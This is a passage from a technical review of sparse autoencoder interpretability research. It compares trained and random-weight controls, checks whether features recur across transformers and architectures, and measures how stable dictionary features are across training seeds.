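Many of this dictionary's features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. This makes sense because each token still has its own fixed vector after the shuffling, so it produces similar activations each time it appears.

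The shuffled transformer's higher median score on Claude's activation test was an exception, and the other results favoured A/1:

| Test | A/1 features | Features of the shuffled transformer | Neurons of transformer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude predicts activations: all features | Middle | Highest median | Lowest |
| The same, without single-token features | Highest | Similar to polysemantic neurons | Low |
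| Human scoring | Median 12 | One group at 0, another between 0 and A/1 | Median 0 |
| Claude judges the promoted tokens (median) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The first two rows differ because the two dictionaries contain different shares of single-token features. Suppose single-token features score 0.8 in both dictionaries, but make up 60 per cent of the shuffled transformer's features and only 20 per cent of A/1's. Suppose the remaining features score 0.2 for the shuffled transformer and 0.5 for A/1. The median is then 0.8 for the shuffled transformer and 0.5 for A/1, although A/1's single-token features score the same and its other features score higher.

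Single-token features are easy to score because an explanation only has to name the token. Test examples that put the same tokens in other contexts don't make this harder, because a feature that fires on every "span" also fires in those examples.

The team counted a feature as single-token if the token it fired on most strongly was the same in all 20 examples from its highest activation interval. A feature for "the" in machine learning papers would meet this definition, even though it depends on context. The team found that the shuffled transformer's single-token features fit the name better, because they fired on the same token even at their weakest activations.

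The human scores and the judgements of promoted tokens are less independent than they appear in the table. Shuffling scrambles the later matrices as well as the earlier ones, so the promoted tokens are bound to look random, and Bricken and colleagues call the chance-level result unsurprising. The human rubric also gives points for promoted tokens, and a feature that gets none of those points can score at most 11 out of 14. Part of A/1's lead in the human scores therefore comes from the scrambling of the later matrices.

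The second row is therefore the fairest comparison, because it depends only on activations and leaves out the single-token features. It supports the team's conclusion that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would, though the support is stronger for some features than for others. A feature of A/1 that fires on every occurrence of one token might appear without any training. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose, or for base64 that decodes to readable text, is much harder to explain that way. The same is probably true of the Arabic feature, since shuffling gives the various Arabic tokens unrelated vectors and leaves little reason for one feature to respond to them all.

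### Random weights in larger models

Heap and colleagues ran the same kind of control on the Pythia models, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either keeping the trained token vectors or randomizing them too. They also used the models' weights from before training. In another control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

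In the largest model, automated scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while scores for the noise control were close to chance. High scores therefore seem to require a consistent vector for each token, but not a trained network. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored worse than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues write that the Anthropic study also found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer, but the median score was higher for shuffled weights, which contradicts their claim.

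They then looked for a measure that would separate the two. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation spreads over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$, measured over its strongest examples. A feature that fires on one token has $H=0$, and one that divides its activation equally among ten tokens has $H\approx2.3$. In the trained models, $H$ tended to increase from layer to layer. In the randomised models it stayed low, and features with high $H$ tended to have poor explanations. Only the trained models had a group of features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well. Those features are better evidence of learning, but they don't show up in a score averaged over all features.

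A short calculation shows how a random network can have readable features. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\mathbf{z}$. This changes the directions but not the sparse list $\mathbf{z}$, so an autoencoder could still recover it. Language is already sparse, because each position holds only one token from a large vocabulary. In further experiments, random MLP layers seemed to make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether this matters more than the sparsity already in the input.

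The result may not hold for other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not match any single sparse part of the input.

### Random dictionaries for trained models

Korznikov and colleagues reversed the control. They left the language models trained and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at random and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third version fixed the encoder's weight vectors, which largely determine when each feature fires. These are some of the results for one layer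 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder vectors fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the editing test, a procedure learns which feature values to copy from a word such as "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. Even random directions allowed some successful edits. This supports the objection that an effect on predictions doesn't prove that a direction is a unit of the model. But the edits can change many features at once, so they are weaker evidence against a result like the pinning of the Arabic feature, where changing a single direction was enough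 to affect the model's output.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate several of their results when they conclude that their baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders. In the detection test, where guessing scores 0.50, a drop from 0.72 to 0.66 loses more than a quarter of the advantage over chance. In their significance tests, the fully trained autoencoder came out ahead in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

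The version that comes closest is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point $\mathbf{r}$ can be written as $0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is any direction at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a real feature is almost at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$, so training can turn $\mathbf{v}$ towards the feature and reach a similarity of about 0.6. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but 0.6 could be enough for many tests.

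Korznikov and colleagues' result for written explanations is harder to dismiss as a training problem. GPT-4o-mini predicted which passages activate a feature, with an accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their random start. With random encoder vectors, about 30 per cent of the features still scored above 0.7. The researchers present all these results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgement on sparse autoencoders.

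Logit weights should be a harder test for a random dictionary to pass, because in a one-layer transformer they depend only on a feature's direction and the transformer's own matrices. If a researcher fixed the directions at random and trained the encoder on transformer A, a feature might come to fire on Hebrew, but the training could not change which tokens its direction promotes. Claude's judgements of those tokens should then be close to 50 per cent correct, well below the median of 74 per cent for A/1.

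## The same features in other transformers

To find out how far features recur in another network, Bricken and colleagues looked for a counterpart in transformer B's dictionary B/1 for every feature in A/1. The four features they had tested in detail all have close matches:

| Kind of text | Feature in A/1 | Best match in B/1 | Activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | B/1/1334 | 0.91 |
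| Hebrew script | A/1/416 | B/1/1901 | 0.92 |
| DNA | A/1/2937 | B/1/3680 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 |

Base64 features turned up so regularly that the team used their presence to check whether a new dictionary had trained properly.

These four matches are better than average. Across A/1, the median correlation between a feature and its best match is 0.72. If two features were either on or off and equally common, this correlation would mean that they shared 72 per cent of their tokens. The same search among neurons gave a median of 0.46. Each feature had about eight times as many possible partners as each neuron, which may account for part of the gap.

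A feature may have a poor match because the transformers learned different features, or because the two dictionaries split the same features differently. Suppose A/1 has a feature for "the" in machine learning papers, while B/1 has only a broader one for "the" in all technical prose. If a fifth of the tokens that activate the broad feature come from machine learning papers, the two features correlate at about 0.45 ($\sqrt{1/5}$), even if both transformers process this text the same way.

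### Features that fire together but have different logit weights

Activation correlation measures how closely two features' firing patterns match. Correlating their logit weights across the vocabulary compares their effects on the model's output. For the Arabic pair, the activation correlation is 0.91, but the logit weight similarity is only 0.23.

Both features give Arabic tokens high weights. The low figure comes from the many other tokens, whose weights form a cloud around zero and are almost unrelated in the two transformers. Bricken and colleagues call this interference. Ideally, these weights might all be zero, but superposition with other features prevents it. The MLP layer's output has only 128 numbers, which determine a feature's weights for the entire vocabulary, so raising the weights of Arabic tokens also slightly shifts those of unrelated tokens. In a transformer trained from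 different starting weights, these shifts would fall on different tokens.

A simple model shows how much the cloud can lower the correlation. Let a fraction $p$ of the vocabulary have an extra weight $m$ in both features, and add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. The correlation is then

$$r=\frac{p(1-p)\,m^2}{p(1-p)\,m^2+\sigma^2}$$

If 0.5% of the tokens are Arabic and they lie 7.7 standard deviations above the rest, $r$ is about 0.23. The features promote exactly the same tokens, but those tokens are too few to dominate the correlation.

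The most extreme case is a pair of features for citations of the scientific journal PLOS ONE. Both A/1/3949 and B/1/3321 fire on `pone` in codes such as `@pone.0082392` and predict the full stop that follows. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights correlate negatively. The full stop is the only token with a high weight in both. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (an assumed size), a single shared token adds only about 0.02 to the correlation, even if its weight is 30 standard deviations above the mean in both features. A slight negative correlation among the other tokens' weights is enough to outweigh it.

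Those other weights hardly affect the predictions. If the rest of the transformer has already reduced a token's probability to one in a million, adding 0.5 to its logit raises this to about 1.6 in a million. Bricken and colleagues suggest that training may leave such weights uncorrected because their effect is so small.

### Attribution similarity

A better comparison would count only the effects that matter for the prediction. One could ablate every feature on every token and see which predictions get worse, but this would take a great deal of computation. Bricken and colleagues use a cheaper approximation. At each token they multiply the feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that comes next in the text:

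$$a_i(t)=f_i(t)\;v_i(w_{t+1})$$

The attribution similarity of two features is the correlation between their attribution values over a random sample of tokens. The value for feature $i$ on token $t$ is $f_i(t)\,v_i(w_{t+1})$, where $f_i(t)$ is the feature's activation and $v_i(w_{t+1})$ is its logit weight for the actual next token. This product is large and positive when the feature fires and raises the score of the right token.

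When the PLOS ONE features fire, the next token is nearly always a full stop, so each feature's attribution is roughly its activation times a constant. The constant is positive in both transformers, and multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change a correlation. The features' attribution similarity should therefore be close to their activation similarity of 0.98. The conflicting weights have little effect because their tokens almost never follow `pone`.

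Two features can have highly correlated activations but nearly uncorrelated attributions. This would happen if the weights of the feature in B/1 were negative as often as positive for the tokens that follow. Across the dictionary, however, Bricken and colleagues found that attribution similarity correlates closely with activation similarity. They conclude that activation correlation is a good proxy for both kinds of similarity in one-layer models.

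The measure gives little weight to the tokens that a feature suppresses. The base64 feature A/1/2364 helps the model predict the next token partly by keeping the scores of digits low after a single digit. Digits rarely come next there, so this effect barely changes the feature's attribution. A feature in B/1 that lacked this effect could still look like a near-perfect match.

### What transformers A and B share

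A and B have the same architecture, tokenizer and training text. Bricken and colleagues call the agreement between the two "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". Some features depend on the training text. The `pone` features fire on 0.02 per cent of tokens only because the Pile contains so many scientific papers, and they would not help a transformer trained on novels. Similarly, a different tokenizer could remove the reason for a separate base64 feature for single digits.

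Features can match even if the transformers have learned nothing. The dictionary for shuffled weights, for example, has a feature that fires on every "span", which would correlate almost perfectly with a feature that does the same in any other network with the same tokenizer. Single-token features like this probably raise the median correlation for A/1.

Taking the best match for each feature also allows several features to share one partner. If B/1 had a single base64 feature, as A/0 does, all three base64 features of A/1 could match it. If those three split it into equal parts that don't overlap, each would correlate with it at about 0.58. Searching from B/1 to A/1 would reveal the difference, because the one broad feature could have only one best match in A/1. The median of 0.72 therefore doesn't measure what fraction of A/1's features have a partner of their own.

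### An independent replication

Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on a transformer that Anthropic had not trained (*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, 2023). His one-layer model has 2,048 neurons and uses GELU, a smoother activation function than ReLU. It was trained on 22 billion tokens, about 80 per cent web text and 20 per cent Python code. He trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on 2 billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

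Of the first eight features he looked at, excluding very rare ones, six seemed interpretable. One fires on headlines with capitalised words. Another fires on phrases like "and I" and promotes `'ll`, as in "and I'll". Eight features are too few to reliably estimate the percentage that are interpretable, but they show that interpretable features aren't unique to Anthropic's transformers or code.

Nanda's dictionary recovered 92 per cent of the loss. He also tried replacing each activation with its average, which recovered 25 per cent. With that as the baseline, the dictionary still recovers about 89 per cent ($67/75$), so a constant vector accounts for only a modest part of the result in his model.

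He also measured how widely each feature spreads over the neurons by squaring its decoder coefficients. Excluding rare features, the ten largest squares made up less than 35 per cent of the sum of all the squares for 92 per cent of features. One neuron dominated about 4 per cent of the features, and a small group of neurons dominated another 4 per cent. Individual neurons still matter more than they would for random directions, since the coefficients include far more extreme values.

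The median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. As in Anthropic's autoencoders, this difference helps distinguish similar features. For example, if two features have the directions $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf{d}_2=(0.8,0.6)$, an encoder vector along $(0.6,-0.8)$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_2$. It therefore responds to the first feature but not the second, even though its cosine similarity with $\mathbf{d}_1$ is only 0.6.

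Nanda reports a bug that may have affected these results. His code did not keep the decoder directions at length 1, as Anthropic's does.

### The rare features with one encoder direction

About 60 per cent of Nanda's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Removing them lowered the loss recovered only from 92 to 91 per cent. In A/1, 4 per cent of features are dead and 7 per cent are ultralow-density, but the counts aren't directly comparable because Nanda's cut-off is a hundred times higher than Anthropic's. He also reset inactive units in a simpler way.

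Nearly all the rare features had the same encoder direction, with 97.5 per cent of them having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. Their decoder directions were scattered. On one input, 95 per cent of the group fired together. When Nanda trained a second autoencoder on the same model, the same encoder direction appeared, so he suspected that it reflected something real in the transformer, but he could not find out what it meant.

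Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) explains the cluster using the bias that the autoencoder subtracts from its input. Some neurons are only weakly active on all text, so after the subtraction they have almost the same nonzero value for every token. A weight of the opposite sign on one of these neurons lowers the feature's activation by a constant amount. For example, a constant input of 0.1 and a weight of −2 subtract 0.2 every time. Features that never find a useful direction keep receiving updates that push them towards never activating, and they all learn these same weights. Anthropic therefore attributes the cluster to the L1 penalty, which kills features before they become useful.

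The rare cluster weakens the argument from recurrence. A direction can reappear because the training runs share a procedure, even if it represents no kind of text. Bricken and colleagues allowed for this, writing that recurring features might come from dictionary learning "in some consistent way". The Arabic match is stronger evidence because both of its features fire on recognisable text and promote the right tokens.

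### Resemblances judged by eye

Bricken and colleagues also compared their features with units that researchers had reported in quite different models:

| Features | What they respond to or predict | Similar units in earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/45, A/0/119, A/0/317 | Base64, hexadecimal, text in capitals | Neurons in one-layer SoLU models |
| A/0/493, A/0/508 | German, title case | Autoencoder features in a six-layer transformer |
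| A/0/14, A/4/22414 | French, prime factors | Features found with linear probes |
| A/3/16085, A/3/13683 | Places in Australia and Canada | Region neurons in a model of images and text |

SoLU is an activation function that Anthropic designed to make neurons more monosemantic. The base64 neuron in a SoLU model was found without an autoencoder, so dictionary learning can't have created it. Like the base64 features, it promotes random-looking mixed-case tokens. In larger SoLU models, Anthropic described separate neurons for the bracket `<` in Python, in chat logs and in HTML, much like the separate feature chains for tags and nicknames in transformer A.

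The researchers matched these pairs by comparing descriptions and did not calculate correlations. The descriptions often came from the examples that activate a unit most strongly, and two units with the same description can differ widely on weaker examples. The model of images and text also has neurons for particular people and for emotions. The one-layer transformer's features for people are much narrower, though A/1/3240 somewhat resembles a neuron for Donald Trump. The researchers found no clear counterpart to the emotion neurons.

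The parallel study by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues supports the method more than it supports a match between any particular features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and found features that were more interpretable than neurons. One of their team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that the similar approaches were "a form of replication", but that the two groups had looked in different parts of the model. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized production model, and again found interpretable features. This showed that dictionary learning was not limited to tiny transformers, but it did not establish that Sonnet has the same features as A/1, which would require measuring both on the same text.

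### Measured matches between language models

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, made such measurements on larger models with the same best-match correlation. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with a model of similar size called Mamba. Mamba has no attention blocks and carries information forward in a running state instead. The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on every layer of both models and recorded the activations on a million tokens of web text:

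| Compared with the features of Pythia-160M | Average best-match correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders on the same model | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

The largest drop therefore comes from retraining the autoencoders on the same model, which lowers the average from 1 to 0.81. Training the transformer from another seed lowers it by a further 0.05, and changing the architecture by only 0.02 more. The figure for Mamba may be slightly too high, because its 24 layers offer more possible matches than Pythia's 12. Individual neurons of Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity in the same comparison.

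More than 30 per cent of the Pythia features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. However, Wang and colleagues noticed that the best matches were mostly simple features that fire on a single word, letter or punctuation mark. Features for more complex themes typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features may respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most, which lowers their correlation even though their meanings are just as similar. The two models also share a tokenizer and were both trained on the Pile, which helps their features match.

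Correlation does not measure how the features are arranged inside each model, and their directions cannot be compared number by number because the models have different neurons. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, pair features by activation correlation and then compare the geometry of the two sets. For example, if the directions for "happy" and "sad" are close in one model, the directions of their partners should be close in the other. They report similar arrangements across diverse language models, but state that they do not measure whether the models have converged on "true features".

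Different tokenizers pose another difficulty, because one may encode "Lagrangian" as a single token and another as three. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, solved this by comparing activations only where tokens from all the tokenizers end at the same point in the text. They trained one dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four must use the same set of features.

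The median correlation of a shared feature's activations between models was 0.785. Ognev and colleagues report that this is 1.8 times the figure for separately trained autoencoders, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44 for the separate ones. Separate autoencoders are the fairer test of whether models learn the same features independently, because the shared dictionary is trained in a way that favours agreement, with one set of active features for all four models and a penalty for errors in reconstructing one model's activations from another's. The estimate of 0.44 is well below Wang and colleagues' 0.74. The different tokenizers and training texts may explain some of the drop, but the two studies also used different autoencoders and searched different numbers of layers.

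A model can be added to the shared dictionary after the dictionary has been trained. Ognev's team trained a dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and trained only an encoder and a decoder for the fourth. The median correlation was again 0.785. This procedure still trains the new encoder to select the same features as the other models, so the result shows that a common set of features can describe the fourth model, but not that a separate autoencoder would have found the same set.

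Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, obtained a similar result after converting the activations of four models into a common form. On matching text, the sets of 32 active features for any two models had a Jaccard overlap (shared features divided by distinct ones) of about 0.6, so about 24 of the 32 were the same. The overlap was in the same range for a model that was not used to train the autoencoder. One of the shared features fires on numbers and another on words for nationalities.

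Features with the same meaning did not always have the same effect on the output. Ognev and colleagues scored how well written descriptions fitted each feature in each model. Three scores, which mainly concern when the feature fires, correlated between models at about 0.92. The score for whether the feature's effect on the output fits its description correlated at only 0.37. In the one-layer transformers, a disagreement like this could be explained by weights that don't matter, which attribution similarity ignores. In the models Ognev and colleagues compared, features act through further layers, so different effects may reflect real differences in how the models use the same information.

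The team also searched for 13 families of concepts from earlier research, including the papers on the one-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet. They tested each family with eight pairs of matched texts. A feature had to respond in the right direction in all four models, and the examples that activated it most strongly in other text had to fit the concept. Most candidates failed, often because they responded to a related topic instead. Six passed, including a feature for evaluative language that responded in both languages tested.

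## How much a dictionary changes when training is repeated

The A/1 and B/1 runs that Bricken and colleagues compared differed in the transformer's starting weights, the autoencoder's starting weights and the tokens used to train the autoencoder. The median correlation of 0.72 therefore doesn't separate the mismatch due to the transformers from the mismatch due to the autoencoders. Separating them requires retraining the autoencoder on the same transformer. The team trained dictionaries with different sizes and L1 penalties, but the paper reports no comparison between two runs on transformer A with the same settings. Later researchers made this comparison on larger models.

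### Matching directions one to one

Two dictionaries for the same transformer describe the same neurons, so researchers can compare their features' directions, usually by cosine similarity. Most of the studies below count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. In 512 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random directions to a given feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.16, so chance alone hardly ever produces a match.

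Unlike the best-match search between A/1 and B/1, one-to-one matching gives every feature its own partner. It picks the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible. (The Hungarian algorithm finds them efficiently.) Take two features from each run, with these invented similarities:

| | X (run 2) | Y (run 2) |
|---|---|---|
| P (run 1) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Q (run 1) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A best-match search pairs both P and Q, from the first run, with X, from the second, for an average similarity of 0.93. One-to-one matching pairs P with Y and Q with X, because those similarities total 1.50, compared with 1.05 for the reverse pairing. The average falls to 0.75, and P no longer counts as having a match. The lower average is more informative here because the second run has only one feature, X, where the first has both P and Q.

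The choice of matching method makes little difference on real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found essentially the same share of matched features with both methods. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried both, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98 per cent.

Whether one compares directions or activations matters more. Suppose two features have the same direction but different encoder biases, so that one fires on twice as many tokens as the other. Their cosine similarity is 1, but their activation correlation would be only about 0.71 if they were simply on or off. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a dictionary can look fairly stable from run to run while the activations it assigns to the same inputs are not. A share of matched directions therefore can't be compared directly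 with the 0.72 for A/1 and B/1.

### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights. They then matched the features of the two autoencoders one-to-one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 per cent of the features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

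The similarities between features from different runs formed two groups, one of close pairs and one of "orphans" with no real counterpart. Seven further runs on Pythia shrank the orphan group, but with nine runs to compare, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features still appeared in that dictionary alone. The curve that best fitted this decline levelled off above zero, so a few more runs would probably not produce a complete list.

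Orphans' written explanations scored lower on average, but many orphans were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature it was matched with in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second dictionary might never have learned that the model distinguishes such citations.

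These figures come mainly from TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty and instead keep the $k$ largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the type that Bricken and colleagues used, agreed more from run to run. This helps explain why earlier work reported stable features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to changes in the random seed, which set both the starting weights and the data samples. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of GPT-2 that used ReLU and smaller dictionaries found over 90 per cent of features in both runs. In their own tests, agreement fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training.

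### Ninety-six runs on one layer

Two runs show whether a feature came back once. To estimate how often each feature comes back, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the vectors that leave one layer of GPT-2. Again only the starting weights differed. For feature $i$ of one chosen run, the reappearance rate is

$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of other runs with a direction at similarity}\ge 0.7}{95}$$

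The average was about 0.75, so a typical feature had a close counterpart in roughly three of every four other runs. This is higher than the 42 per cent for Pythia, but the test is easier because it uses only decoder directions. The dictionaries were also half the size and came from a different model and a different place in the network.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. They also compared several types of autoencoder at the same dictionary size:

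| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. The L1 autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less well. It may be stable partly because it leaves out structure that the other types learn inconsistently. Within TopK, raising $k$ improved the reconstruction and increased the share of unstable features.

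In the main TopK setting, unstable features fired on an average of 0.18 per cent of tokens and stable ones on 0.44 per cent. Unstable features also responded more to spelling and layout. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of explanations for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their explanations alone with 88 per cent accuracy. The removal experiment described earlier showed that the stable features also carried most of the information that mattered for GPT-2's predictions.

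An unstable feature could be noise, or it could be one of several ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found geometric evidence for the second possibility. The unstable directions in a run occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones (an effective 59 to 65 per cent of the space, against about 80 per cent), and they spanned nearly the same subspace from one run to another.

The researchers used artificial data to show how features can fail to reappear when training is repeated. They placed 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane, and made the data by adding up eight features at a time. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can rebuild the same points in a plane. The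 researchers say that this demonstrates a possible mechanism and doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises that way.

On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that recurred across runs fell sharply, although language models could still write explanations of the features that scored well. Agreement between runs is therefore better evidence than a high-scoring explanation that a dictionary has found something the model learned. Single-token features are an exception, because they could recur without any learning.

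### More data, the same reconstruction, different features

A dictionary can also change because it has seen too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the strict test of Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that passed rose steadily:

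| Training vectors | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more features than others. The "same partner" column drops the 0.7 similarity requirement and includes any feature whose encoder and decoder match the same counterpart, which is weak evidence that the two features are the same. In one such pair with low similarity, the feature from the small run fired on the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner fired on mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

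Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million vectors. Bricken and colleagues' score for how much of the layer a dictionary preserves would therefore have given almost no indication of whether its features were reproducible.

The experiment varied the amount of data, so it does not directly measure how much the features depend on the random seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely if the runs had started from unrelated weights. If the runs did start from the same weights, runs with different starting weights might agree even less. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that features must converge as data grows, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data need not make two runs agree. In the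 GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features in the TopK autoencoders stopped falling at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens.

### Three ways to read the disagreement

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations and shouldn't be taken as a list of the units the model uses. The loss has many local minima, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. On this view, the dictionaries from both Pythia runs are legitimate descriptions of the activations. The argument is strong against claims that a dictionary is complete and unique, but weaker against a claim about one feature that appears in every run.

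Gerasimov and colleagues' results fit a more optimistic account, in which nearly every run finds a core of features and each run divides the rest differently. To build a dictionary from this core, they pooled the features of several runs, removed duplicates, kept the most frequent ones and trained the result briefly. This dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. However, the boundary of the core depends on the chosen thresholds, and more than a third of the TopK features in the table above were classed as neither stable nor unstable.

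Some disagreement could also arise because a concept has more than one dimension. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts whose activations in Llama 3.1 8B lie along curves or surfaces, such as years, colours and days of the week. A dictionary has only straight directions, so it covers a curve with several features that each fire on one stretch. Most of their autoencoders represented years with some features for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade.

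Features can divide a curve in many ways. Suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, and four features each cover three months. One run might group January to March, and another February to April. The centres of these groups are 30 degrees apart, so their directions have a similarity of 0.87 and pass the usual test. But the features share only two of their three months, and if they were on or off, their activations would correlate at about 0.67. Both runs describe the circle equally well, and neither grouping is a natural unit. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for unstable dictionaries. Their main experiments show that features divide curves into pieces, but do not measure how the pieces differ between runs.

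Some of the disagreement seems to come from the autoencoder's one-step encoder, though all three accounts treat the disagreement as a property of the model or of the problem. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced this encoder with a search for the best sparse code for each input. Agreement between seeds was 17.6 per cent higher for directions and 35.9 per cent higher for activations than the average for six sparse autoencoders. *Position* (2025) also treats high agreement as attainable and argues that the field should prioritise it. Even with greater agreement, a stronger search may find structure the transformer itself can't read.

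### What this means for the one-layer features

Several properties of A/1 favour consistency between training runs. It uses ReLU with an L1 penalty, it is small by later standards, and it trained on about 8 billion vectors, or roughly 2 million per feature. The reference dictionaries of Ghosh and colleagues had at most about 30,000 per feature. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 30 per cent figure from Llama to A/1. Consistency is more doubtful for the larger dictionaries, especially A/5, which has as many features as the Llama dictionary but was trained on a layer of only 512 neurons.

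The evidence is stronger still for features with close matches in B/1. The Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64 features reappeared when the transformer, autoencoder and training tokens all changed, so changing only the autoencoder would probably not remove them. One comparison can't show how often they would reappear, because a feature that reappears in half of all runs would also pass a single test half the time. Base64 has better evidence, since base64 features appeared regularly across the team's dictionaries.

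Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features in GPT-2 are typically rare and respond to a fixed string, but these traits may not identify the unstable features of A/1. The feature for `pone` in journal citations has both traits, yet it has a nearly perfect match in transformer B.

The three accounts imply different results for the many "the" features. If these features are a convenient division of technical prose, another run on transformer A could divide it by other subjects. If they belong to a stable core, the same subjects should reappear. If the topics form a continuous surface, the features should reappear in shifted form, with one run's field theory feature covering part of what another run's quantum mechanics feature covers. The base64 feature for single digits should change less between runs, because the tokenizer sharply separates single digits from everything else.

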